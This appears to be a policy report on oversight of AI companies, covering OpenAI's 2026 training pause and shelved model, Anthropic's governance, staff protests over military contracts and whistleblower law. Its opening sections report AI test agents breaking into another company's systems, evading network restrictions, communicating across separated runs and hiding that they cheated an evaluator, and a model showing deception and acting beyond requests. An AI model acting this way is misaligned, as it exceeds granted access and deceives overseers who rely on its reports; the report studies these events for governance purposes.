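OpenAI did stop some of its own work in the summer of 2026, after its test agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise a United Nations panel's account of what happened between May and July. The agents got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart, and tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its significance until an audit in July. Until then, a power to halt the work would have been of little use, because nobody knew there was a reason to use it.

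OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) describes how the company responded. It paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some for its next model, Astra, while it secured its systems. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August, once new safety requirements were in place. It was still holding back a few smaller experiments. OpenAI had also concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework, which required stronger safeguards before release.

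A written commitment seems to have had some effect here. The framework already required more protection for a model with these abilities, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it built that protection. An embarrassing accident, rather than a written threshold, prompted the two-week pause. The July letter from AI staff had appeared in the meantime and may have helped, but OpenAI's leaders supported it, and its signers had not asked for a pause.

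Competition was not pushing OpenAI towards caution. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. By then, Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 of its test records after OpenAI's disclosure and found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

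### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Four weeks earlier OpenAI had described the original Astra as its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best kept to what its makers intended, so good results from one version are evidently a poor guide to the next.

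It is not clear who made the decision. Jain explained it, but Ray does not say who made it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the chief executive or someone he designated made final decisions on releases, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, and the board could reverse them. Management therefore most likely shelved the model on the advice of its own safety staff. The Safety and Security Committee could have ordered it, but OpenAI would then have had good reason to say so, because many critics doubt that the committee matters.

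The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. If so, this is a good example of employee voice in its mildest form. A few people who had tested the model told their employer what they found, and the employer changed its plans. They didn't need a petition, and the opinions of the thousands of employees who had never tested the model made no difference.

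The case shows less about what OpenAI would do when stopping would set the company back a lot. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the company lost perhaps a month or two. It also decided at an unusual time, when the heads of several leading AI companies were saying publicly that progress was too fast. Releasing a model known to be deceptive so soon after the Hugging Face affair would have been reckless even for a company that cared only about profit.

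While developing the original Astra, OpenAI already required a model to pass an alignment test before staff could use it internally. OpenAI lists this test as a "blocking alignment evaluation process" in its safety overview for that model, GPT-6 Astra. The timing matters because the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, long before any decision about release.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

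Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust holds Class T shares, a special class whose only important right is to elect directors. The number of directors it elects was to grow over time to a majority of the board. Trustees cannot stop a release themselves, but they can elect directors who would stop one and replace directors who would not.

Under the original design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case an untried arrangement went wrong, and the required majority was to rise as the trust gained power. Fried and Reiter favour this override, but people who worry more about investors than about trustees see it as the trust's weakest point.

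Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. According to Fortune's report on the share structure that month, the trust will keep electing a majority of the board, a power that has no end date but can be amended. That description does not make clear whether the old supermajority clause still governs amendments or whose agreement they now require.

The filing also describes a holding company, owned by the seven co-founders, whose single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the trust's seats. The founders will therefore win any of these votes that needs only a simple majority, even if every other shareholder votes against them. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing this voting power. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

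This could considerably change the effect of the override. Suppose, for illustration, that stockholders need 75% of all votes to amend the trust, and that the founders' votes count. Public investors would have at most 49.9%, so they could not reach 75% without the founders, while the founders would need only about half of the other votes. A clause that once protected investors from the trustees would then mainly give the founders a veto over changes to the trust and a fair chance of making changes they wanted.

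If the founders' shares do not count towards such a vote, outside investors can still override the trust, which leaves it more exposed to market pressure and reliant on investors' patience. If the shares do count, the arrangement relies on the founders' character. Employees with ordinary shares would have little influence in either case unless they voted with one of the larger groups.

The trustees have one advantage over the founders' share. If they control most of the board, their directors can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, even though he is a founder. OpenAI's directors had the same right in 2023, and nothing in the filing, as Fortune describes it, would stop Anthropic's staff from reacting as OpenAI's staff did.

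The trust has appointed directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. Neither the trust nor its directors are known to have stopped a model.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework was the most demanding in the industry at the end of 2025, but it still scored low against standards from other industries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of every rival would have scored 54%.

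Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Anthropic did better on one related point, as the only company to describe in detail something like an executive responsible for risk. The scores measure what companies put in writing, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly.

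Two months later Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, arguing that stopping alone would mostly let rivals overtake it. The protected board did not block the change. Under earlier versions of the policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of it proposed changes, and the directors approved them after consulting the trust. One director publicly defended the new flexibility. The board appears to have agreed with management, and nobody overruled it as staff and investors had overruled OpenAI's board.

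If the guardians' job is to keep a company to its word, they failed at the first serious test. But they may have judged correctly if their job is to decide what best serves the mission, because a promise that made no one safer was not worth keeping. Still, if a good argument about competitors can always persuade a board, that board gives outsiders no more assurance than management's own judgement does.

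Anthropic attributed the policy rewrite to its rivals, and there is little reason to doubt that they mattered. Investors may have mattered too, though there is no sign that any of them asked for the change. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which commit it for years. A company with obligations on that scale could hardly afford a long pause, whether or not anyone mentioned this when it rewrote the policy.

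Little is public about how Anthropic's staff reacted in February. The best-known criticism from inside the company came in September and was about the AI race as a whole. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned and accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed and leads a team that tests Anthropic's safety methods, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. These remarks do not show what most of their colleagues thought of the pledge, and there is no evidence that staff pressure caused the change or came close to preventing it.

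Stelling and colleagues note that California's law on frontier AI lets the state fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also a reason to make fewer of them, because a company that expects to break a commitment can avoid the fine by deleting it first.

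### The charge that Anthropic is not safe

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported. The organisers also cite the February decision. The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

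Some of the signers are safety researchers, and others want AI to develop faster. The two groups can agree that Anthropic is inconsistent while disagreeing about what it should do. The statement is therefore better evidence of how widely people distrust the company than of support for a binding commitment to pause.

The charge of inconsistency is partly fair. In September, Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its most capable models more slowly. That is consistent with dropping a promise to stop alone, if he thinks only a joint slowdown would help. It is less consistent with what Anthropic insisted in August, that it did not need to slow down. The reasons the company gave in February remain its best defence, but they would justify almost anything short of being the most reckless developer, because a rival is nearly always close behind.

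Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to the company, and compared this to bank supervision. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome it but think the comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. A bank does not decide whether its supervisor is paid. If the bank ignores a warning, the supervisor can follow a known series of steps that ends with the power to freeze a product or demand more capital. An evaluator who has only access and a right to publish lacks both this independence and these powers.

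They add that, as far as they can see, no AI laboratory has yet described who outside the company can stop anything it does. OpenAI's committee is a partial exception, since its chair sits only on the foundation's board and the company cannot dismiss him. Governments and courts can also intervene without a company's consent. But the complaint seems accurate about what Anthropic and most other companies have set up for themselves.

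### Applying the four requirements

| Arrangement | Named decision owner | Date | Number | Stop used or tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Kolter chairs it, but four members decide | Powers confirmed October 2025 | No known count of decisions it changed | No known halt |
| OpenAI's pause in training | None named | Summer 2026; largest run restarted 28 August | Two weeks, longer for some runs | Used |
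| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | None named; Jain explained it | Confirmed 28 September 2026 | None known | Used |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees together | Announced 2023 | A majority of board seats | No known stop |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Management proposed changes, directors approved them | September 2023 to February 2026 | None known | No known use before Anthropic dropped it |

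No arrangement passes the test, because none has both a known stop and someone publicly responsible for it. The dates and effects of OpenAI's two real stops are known, but not who was responsible for them, so nobody outside the company knows whom to question if it one day decides the other way. Members of the legally protected bodies are at least collectively responsible for their decisions, but those bodies are not known to have stopped anything. They may still have been useful, since managers may have been more careful because Kolter's committee could have overruled them, and Anthropic's directors may have turned down proposals that never became public.

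An untested power to stop a company can fail when it is needed. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Credit Suisse, which collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Its Swiss supervisor had worried about the bank for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest one. OpenAI's directors had a similar experience that year, when they first used their strongest power in the middle of a crisis and had no evidence ready to show the staff.

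Both companies could test their oversight on a small scale. Kolter's committee could order a two-day halt to a minor release while an expert for the attorneys general observes how quickly OpenAI obeys, what information reaches the committee, and whether anyone gets around the order. Anthropic's trustees have no power to order a halt, so they would first have to ask their directors to create it.

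## Staff protests over military and government contracts

Employees with no vote have achieved clearer results than the protected boards at OpenAI and Anthropic. They got Google to drop a military contract, and they may have helped persuade Microsoft to cut off services to an army unit. In these disputes, staff asked for restraint while managers wanted to continue the work. Google made the largest concession, but the rules it adopted afterwards lasted less than seven years.

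### Project Maven and Google's AI principles

Google supplied some of the technology for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret drone footage. Staff anger grew after the news site Gizmodo revealed the company's role in March 2018, according to *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018). In an internal petition, employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and enforce a policy that Google and its contractors would never build warfare technology. The petition had over 3,100 signatures when The New York Times published *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, and later more than 4,000, about 6% of Alphabet's roughly 70,000 staff. Gizmodo reported that the signers feared the military would repurpose the technology once it had it; they did not accuse Google of seeking combat work.

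Google first defended the contract. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, tried to reassure staff at a company-wide meeting, and a spokesman said most of those who signed had done so before Google could explain itself, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. Digital Trends' *Google reportedly plans to end involvement with Project Maven* reports that about a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Press reports put its initial value at $9 million to $15 million, though Google's sales staff had hoped it would grow to $250 million a year.

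A week later Google published a set of AI principles, which ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms. That October it withdrew from bidding for a much larger deal, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required.

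On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the passage about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. When asked why, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the post and later said that the principles had not changed. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, reasonably finds this claim impossible to reconcile with the deletion. Google now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms, which leaves managers to decide each case.

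The staff had asked for a written policy and largely got one, but the managers who wrote it could delete it without anyone else's consent. The Pentagon also continued Maven with other contractors. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because of what had happened in 2018.

### The DeepMind letter of 2024

In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner quotes Hassabis as saying that Google's 2014 agreement to buy DeepMind barred the use of the laboratory's technology for military or intelligence purposes. In 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts. TIME reported that the signatories thought Google's cloud business was breaking the company's own AI rules by selling DeepMind's technology to armed forces. They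 wanted Google to investigate, cut off military users and set up a new governance body.

Google did none of this. It said its main Israeli contract, Project Nimbus, was not aimed at sensitive or classified military work. One signer called this statement "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser", according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. Nine months after the letter, Google deleted the rule the signers had accused it of breaking. Some DeepMind staff have since turned to a union.

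The terms of Project Nimbus help explain why the letter failed. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that Google and Amazon share the $1.2 billion contract, which forbids them to shut down their services in Israel or deny them to particular parts of the government. Google could leave Maven by letting a small contract expire, but it would probably have had to break a large one to satisfy the DeepMind signers.

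### Microsoft and the Israeli military

A group of current and former Microsoft employees called No Azure for Apartheid wants the company to end all its contracts with the Israeli military. (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service.) Its petition drew more than a thousand signatures from a workforce of about 228,000. Microsoft dismissed two organisers in October 2024 after they held a vigil at its headquarters, and several more employees in 2025 after they interrupted company events. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its products to target or harm people in Gaza.

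On 6 August The Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Nine days later Microsoft opened a formal review and said that its standard terms forbid storing data from mass surveillance of civilians (Microsoft, 2025). Later that month protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company dismissed at least four employees over the sit-in and other protests on its campus. On 25 September Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled some of its services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

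The protesters pointed out that this came within a month of their sit-in, but the review had started before the sit-in, and Smith said the Guardian article had prompted it. The journalists had supplied a specific fact that Microsoft had missed or been unable to see in its earlier inquiry. The protests may still have mattered, since such an article threatens a company more when its staff are already angry.

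The result was narrow. A spokesman for the group said that "the vast majority" of Microsoft's contract with the Israeli military remained intact, according to a copy of a Verge report on techyes. The unit seems to have moved its recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon instead, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*. The surveillance probably continued without Microsoft.

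### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic sold its Claude models to the US Department of Defense under terms that barred their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept those terms, and Anthropic refused. In early March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and his department ordered the company's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

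Anthropic's managers were already refusing, so the main staff letters came from rival companies. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* describes one, "We Will Not Be Divided", in which employees asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to stand together in refusing the same two uses. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* counted 573 signers from Google and 93 from OpenAI on 28 February. Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by 10 March. By then, employees of both companies had also signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

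The appeal for unity failed when OpenAI, which had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, agreed its own deal within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Nolan that the contract seemed to rule out certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, though OpenAI had published only a small part of it. The protest may have improved the contract but did not stop it, and nobody can separate the employees' influence from the customers'.

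Google's staff had more time to act because their company did not sign until April. More than 600 of them asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work, including over 20 directors and vice presidents who signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google signed the contract anyway. It states that the military should not use Google's models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but experts told Nolan that this wording is not binding. Google must also adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

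Several people left Google DeepMind over the contract. Turner resigned in June. 王 (2026) reports in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* that Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori followed in October, and that Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto what the Pentagon did with its AI. Collins (2026) reports in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director also resigned over the company's Pentagon contracts. None of these departures is known to have changed the contract.

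Anthropic has kept its limits, but the courts have not settled whether it must continue to bear the consequences. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations against it as unlawful retaliation. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1 (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, and Morse expects the court to grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

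### Why some protests worked

| Case | Signers | Cost of giving way | Result by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maven, 2018 | Over 4,000, about 6% of Alphabet | A small contract close to expiry | Google left Maven, but deleted its weapons pledge in 2025 |
| DeepMind letter, 2024 | Nearly 200, about 5% of DeepMind | Probably a breach of a $1.2 billion contract | No concession |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Over 1,000, under 1% of staff | Some services to one unit | Partial withdrawal |
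| OpenAI, 2026 | 93 on the joint letter by 28 February | A new contract and the Pentagon's goodwill | Contract kept, with a promise to renegotiate parts |
| Google, 2026 | Over 600, under 1% of Alphabet | A new contract and a risk of punishment | No known concession |

The share of staff who signed does not explain much about why some protests succeeded. Maven's opponents and the DeepMind signers made up about the same share of their workforces, but only Maven's opponents won. Press attention does not explain the difference very well either, because newspapers covered all the protests. It seems to have helped most at Microsoft, where journalists found evidence that a customer was breaking the company's terms.

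The results fit better with how much the companies stood to lose by making concessions. Google and Microsoft made theirs when they had little to lose. By 2026 the government could punish a company for refusing its terms, as it had punished Anthropic, and Google could say that most of its competitors had accepted similar terms. Staff had also become easier to ignore. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees and that after 2018 the company had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they used to organise. An anonymous DeepMind researcher said some colleagues had never heard of the April letter.

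Turner tried to solve this problem by relying on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models. He judged that Google could easily do without a hundred research engineers, but not without Dean. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to him, helped persuade him to sign the court brief for Anthropic, and met him for lunch in March, but Google still signed the contract.

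Turner infers from the lack of any binding concession in the contract that Dean never threatened to leave. That is plausible, but Dean might have made the threat and Pichai might have decided that angering the Pentagon would be worse than losing him. Dean did leave by August, for reasons he has not made public, but Google had already signed the deal by then. The episode therefore does not show whether a threat from one hard-to-replace employee would have worked, though it suggests that such employees are less willing to use their leverage than their colleagues hope.

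The outcome of these protests probably depended most on whether management already agreed with staff. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms because its leaders wanted to, and Microsoft enforced a rule it already had. Maven is the only case here in which staff clearly made managers give up something they wanted to keep. Five well-known disputes are too few to confirm this, especially as petitions that managers quietly granted or suppressed may never have reached the press.

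### What US labour law protects

American employees who protest about what their company sells have much weaker legal protection than those who protest about pay. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act lets employees in private companies act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that it protected seven non-union workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) the court extended it to wider political causes that affect people as employees, such as the minimum wage, but said that some causes have too little to do with employees' interests to be protected.

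That protection probably does not cover a petition against a contract because the product may kill people abroad, in which case a company could lawfully dismiss the organisers. Staff would be more likely to be protected if they asked managers not to punish anyone who refuses weapons work, because that request concerns their own jobs. They therefore have a reason to put both demands in one letter, though a labour board might still decide that the letter was mainly about the product.

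Employees can also lose legal protection because of how they protest. In 1953 the Supreme Court let a television company dismiss technicians whose leaflets attacked the quality of its programmes without mentioning their contract dispute. In 1939 it had ruled against workers who occupied a factory, even though their employer had broken labour law. The employees who occupied Smith's office would therefore have had a weak case even if they had been protesting about their wages.

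Federal labor law does not cover supervisors. Many of the directors and vice presidents who signed the April 2026 letter to Pichai presumably manage other people, so they took a legal risk that an ordinary engineer might not have faced. State law offers some protection. California forbids employers to control employees' political activities or to influence them by threatening dismissal, though it is less clear that this covers a workplace campaign against the employer's own contracts.

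This leaves most protesters relying on their value to the company. Liguori said people at Google feared reprisals and felt watched. Google said it had safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation. If Liguori is right, petitions about weapons will undercount the staff who object, especially those easiest to replace.

### Whether staff should decide

In *AI Guardrails and Corporate Governance*, the corporate director Betsy Atkins (2026) argues for leaving such decisions to others. She asks whether a company should base business decisions for its shareholders on social and political values, and she thinks boards should watch for leaders who let personal politics shrink the company's market. A customer who sees an AI company refuse one lawful use will wonder what it might refuse next. She borrows an example from a podcast, in which a model that favours access to abortion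 stops working in a state that bans abortion.

This is a rather weak argument about directors' legal duties, given the business judgment rule, and it is weaker still for a public benefit corporation like Anthropic. Atkins's point about the financial cost is stronger. Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and neither the staff who signed letters at other companies nor most of the public bore any of that loss.

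In her military example, drones attack a base that has 90 seconds' warning while its personnel are asleep, and only an autonomous system could react in time. The appeals court majority similarly worried that overly constrained models might shut down during an important operation. These concerns are a good reason to draft limits carefully. Turner's proposal to Google would have allowed missile defence while forbidding autonomous targeting without human control, so a company can let its models defend the base without accepting every lawful use.

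The argument from democracy is harder to answer, which is that voters choose the government that directs the army, while the engineers are unelected. Altman made this point when he said it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Some of the protesters live in London and cannot vote in American elections.

One reply is that a company which declines to sell something does not stop the government from buying it elsewhere. The San Francisco judge drew a similar distinction when she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic for its refusal (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). This argument is a good defence of one company's choice but a poorer one of the joint letter, which called for the leading developers to refuse together. If they had all done so, a few companies would have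 had something close to a veto over part of American defence policy.

Supporters of the letter could answer that elected lawmakers have not really decided these questions. Legal experts told Nolan that, because the law has not caught up, American authorities are allowed to buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which can amount to mass surveillance. "Any lawful use" then leaves the decision to defence officials, who are also unelected. But that is mainly an argument for new legislation, and it does not show why a company's staff should decide in the meantime.

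The worry about factions is most serious when staff object to who a customer is rather than to how it uses the product. Microsoft forbids anyone to store data from mass surveillance of civilians on its cloud, and people of any party can accept that rule if the company applies it to every government. Staff who demand an end to all business with one country's army are asking the company to take a side in a war. A workforce with different politics could use the same kind of protest to cut off customers whom today's protesters support.

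Companies can give staff a real hearing on these contracts without letting them decide. Turner's 25-page proposal would have created a seven-member review body appointed by the chief scientist, with two seats for the cloud business, which wanted the sales. The body could have delayed a contract by at most ten days and advised Pichai, who could have overruled it. Google's AI staff would have learned of any such decision in a yearly report. To abolish the body, Google would have had to give notice and disclose any breaches it had found. The body could also have appealed to Alphabet's board, though Turner was willing to give up that clause in negotiations. Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy staff. They sent Turner to more junior colleagues, who told him to expect an answer in months, and Google signed within weeks.

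## Resignation, whistleblowing and the dismissal of dissenters

An engineer who has seen a model cheat on its safety tests can tell a board more than a thousand colleagues who have not. The directors can ask for the logs, question the testing team and probably learn within days whether she is right. Most of the petitions against military contracts, by contrast, were about values and gave directors little to verify.

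In an example with invented numbers, directors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and a tester then tells them she has found one. If she would make this report 60% of the time when the flaw exists and 2% of the time when it does not, the directors should raise their estimate to about 77%. Next, 300 colleagues who have never seen the tests sign a letter calling the model safe. They rely on the company's summary, so they would sign 95% of the time if the model were sound and 90% of the time if it were flawed. After receiving the letter, the directors should lower their estimate by about one percentage point.

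A tester who reports a problem may still be wrong. Sutskever was one of the best-informed people at OpenAI in 2023, yet his memo repeated claims from Murati that he had not checked. A board should investigate such a report but need not do what the tester recommends.

Sometimes a warning never reaches the people who make the decision. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger the next morning because of the cold. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission found that the officials who made the final decision had not known of the engineers' original advice.

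A dissenter needs a way to reach the board without going through her managers. She also needs protection, because few people will go to the board if they may lose their job or their shares for doing so. And someone must be required to answer her. Otherwise the directors can leave her warning unread, and she will have to choose between keeping quiet and going to a newspaper.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

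In mid-May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, left the company. OpenAI had set up the team ten months earlier to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. Leike wrote publicly that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, estimated that summer that the number of staff working on the long-term dangers of AGI had fallen from about 30 to 16. In October the policy researcher Miles Brundage also left (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). Brundage said he wanted to publish more freely, and that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI.

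Much as Hirschman would have predicted, the people most worried about safety, who could easily find other work, left first. But most of those who left that year said very little about why, and in May the news site Vox found part of the explanation in OpenAI's exit documents.

OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose the vested units they had already earned. The company could also exclude former employees from its tender offers, which is a serious threat in a private company because units are worth little to someone who cannot sell them.

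Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, which put his vested equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his stake at nearly $2 million, and he said it was about 85% of his family's wealth. The day after Vox's first article, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause allowing it to, and that the clause embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the non-disparagement agreement.

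Altman may not have read everything he signed. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee who joined the former employees' brief in Musk's lawsuit, accused him of lying to staff about how much he had known, The Decoder reported. Markov was working for Anthropic, a competitor, by then, so he was not a neutral judge of Altman.

Former employees who hold equity have a reason to stay quiet even without such a clause. Markov told Fortune (2025) that "a large fraction of my life's savings are in OpenAI equity" and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. His criticism is more credible because he spoke against his own interest. But other shareholders may have made the same calculation and said nothing, and a board would never hear from them.

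In July 2024 some OpenAI staff complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They alleged that the company's agreements had required employees to give up the rewards the law offers whistleblowers and to get the company's consent before speaking to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make lawful disclosures. The commission is not known to have taken action against the company over the complaint.

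### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six of the thirteen withheld their names. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies they were concerned about. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, they added, because those laws mostly cover illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

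- A company will not make or enforce an agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and will not punish such criticism by withholding money that people have already earned.
- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- It will support open criticism, and let people raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
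- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle is easy to accept after the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements. The company had already dropped the worst terms, and it later published its policy on raising concerns. The second principle would give dissenters a way to bypass management.

The fourth principle is contentious. Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, objected at the time that it would in effect let safety staff disclose confidential material whenever they thought it right. He thought such disclosures could be dangerous even when well-intentioned. The signers partly answered this by accepting that people should first use an anonymous internal process wherever an adequate one exists, but the employee still has to decide whether that process has failed. If a board investigates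 a warning for three weeks and then rejects it, the board has done its job, but the person who gave the warning may well think the process failed.

Requiring directors to reply in writing by a fixed date would narrow this dispute. An employee who went public before that date would clearly have acted too early, while one who waited past it without getting a reply would have a much better excuse.

### What the law covers and leaves out

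| Law | Who it covers | Which disclosures | To whom | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate or fix the problem | Court orders and legal fees |
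| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill | Current and former staff; contractors too in a 2026 version | Security lapses, breaches of federal law, and substantial and specific dangers | Federal officials, Congress, or the employer | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| EU whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Staff, former staff, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and directors | Breaches of the AI Act | An internal channel, an authority, or in some cases the public | Set by each country |

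California's law helps most of the people in this account because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco. However, it sets a high threshold for danger. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law also protects few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards critics had wanted. The new law probably does not protect an engineer who trains models but whose job does not include assessing risk, even if she is the first to notice a danger.

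That engineer has another option if her company breaks its own published safety framework. SB 53 makes such a breach unlawful for the largest developers, and an older Californian law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to the authorities or to a superior. She is therefore likely to be better protected if she reports that the company ignored its framework than if she reports that the model is dangerous.

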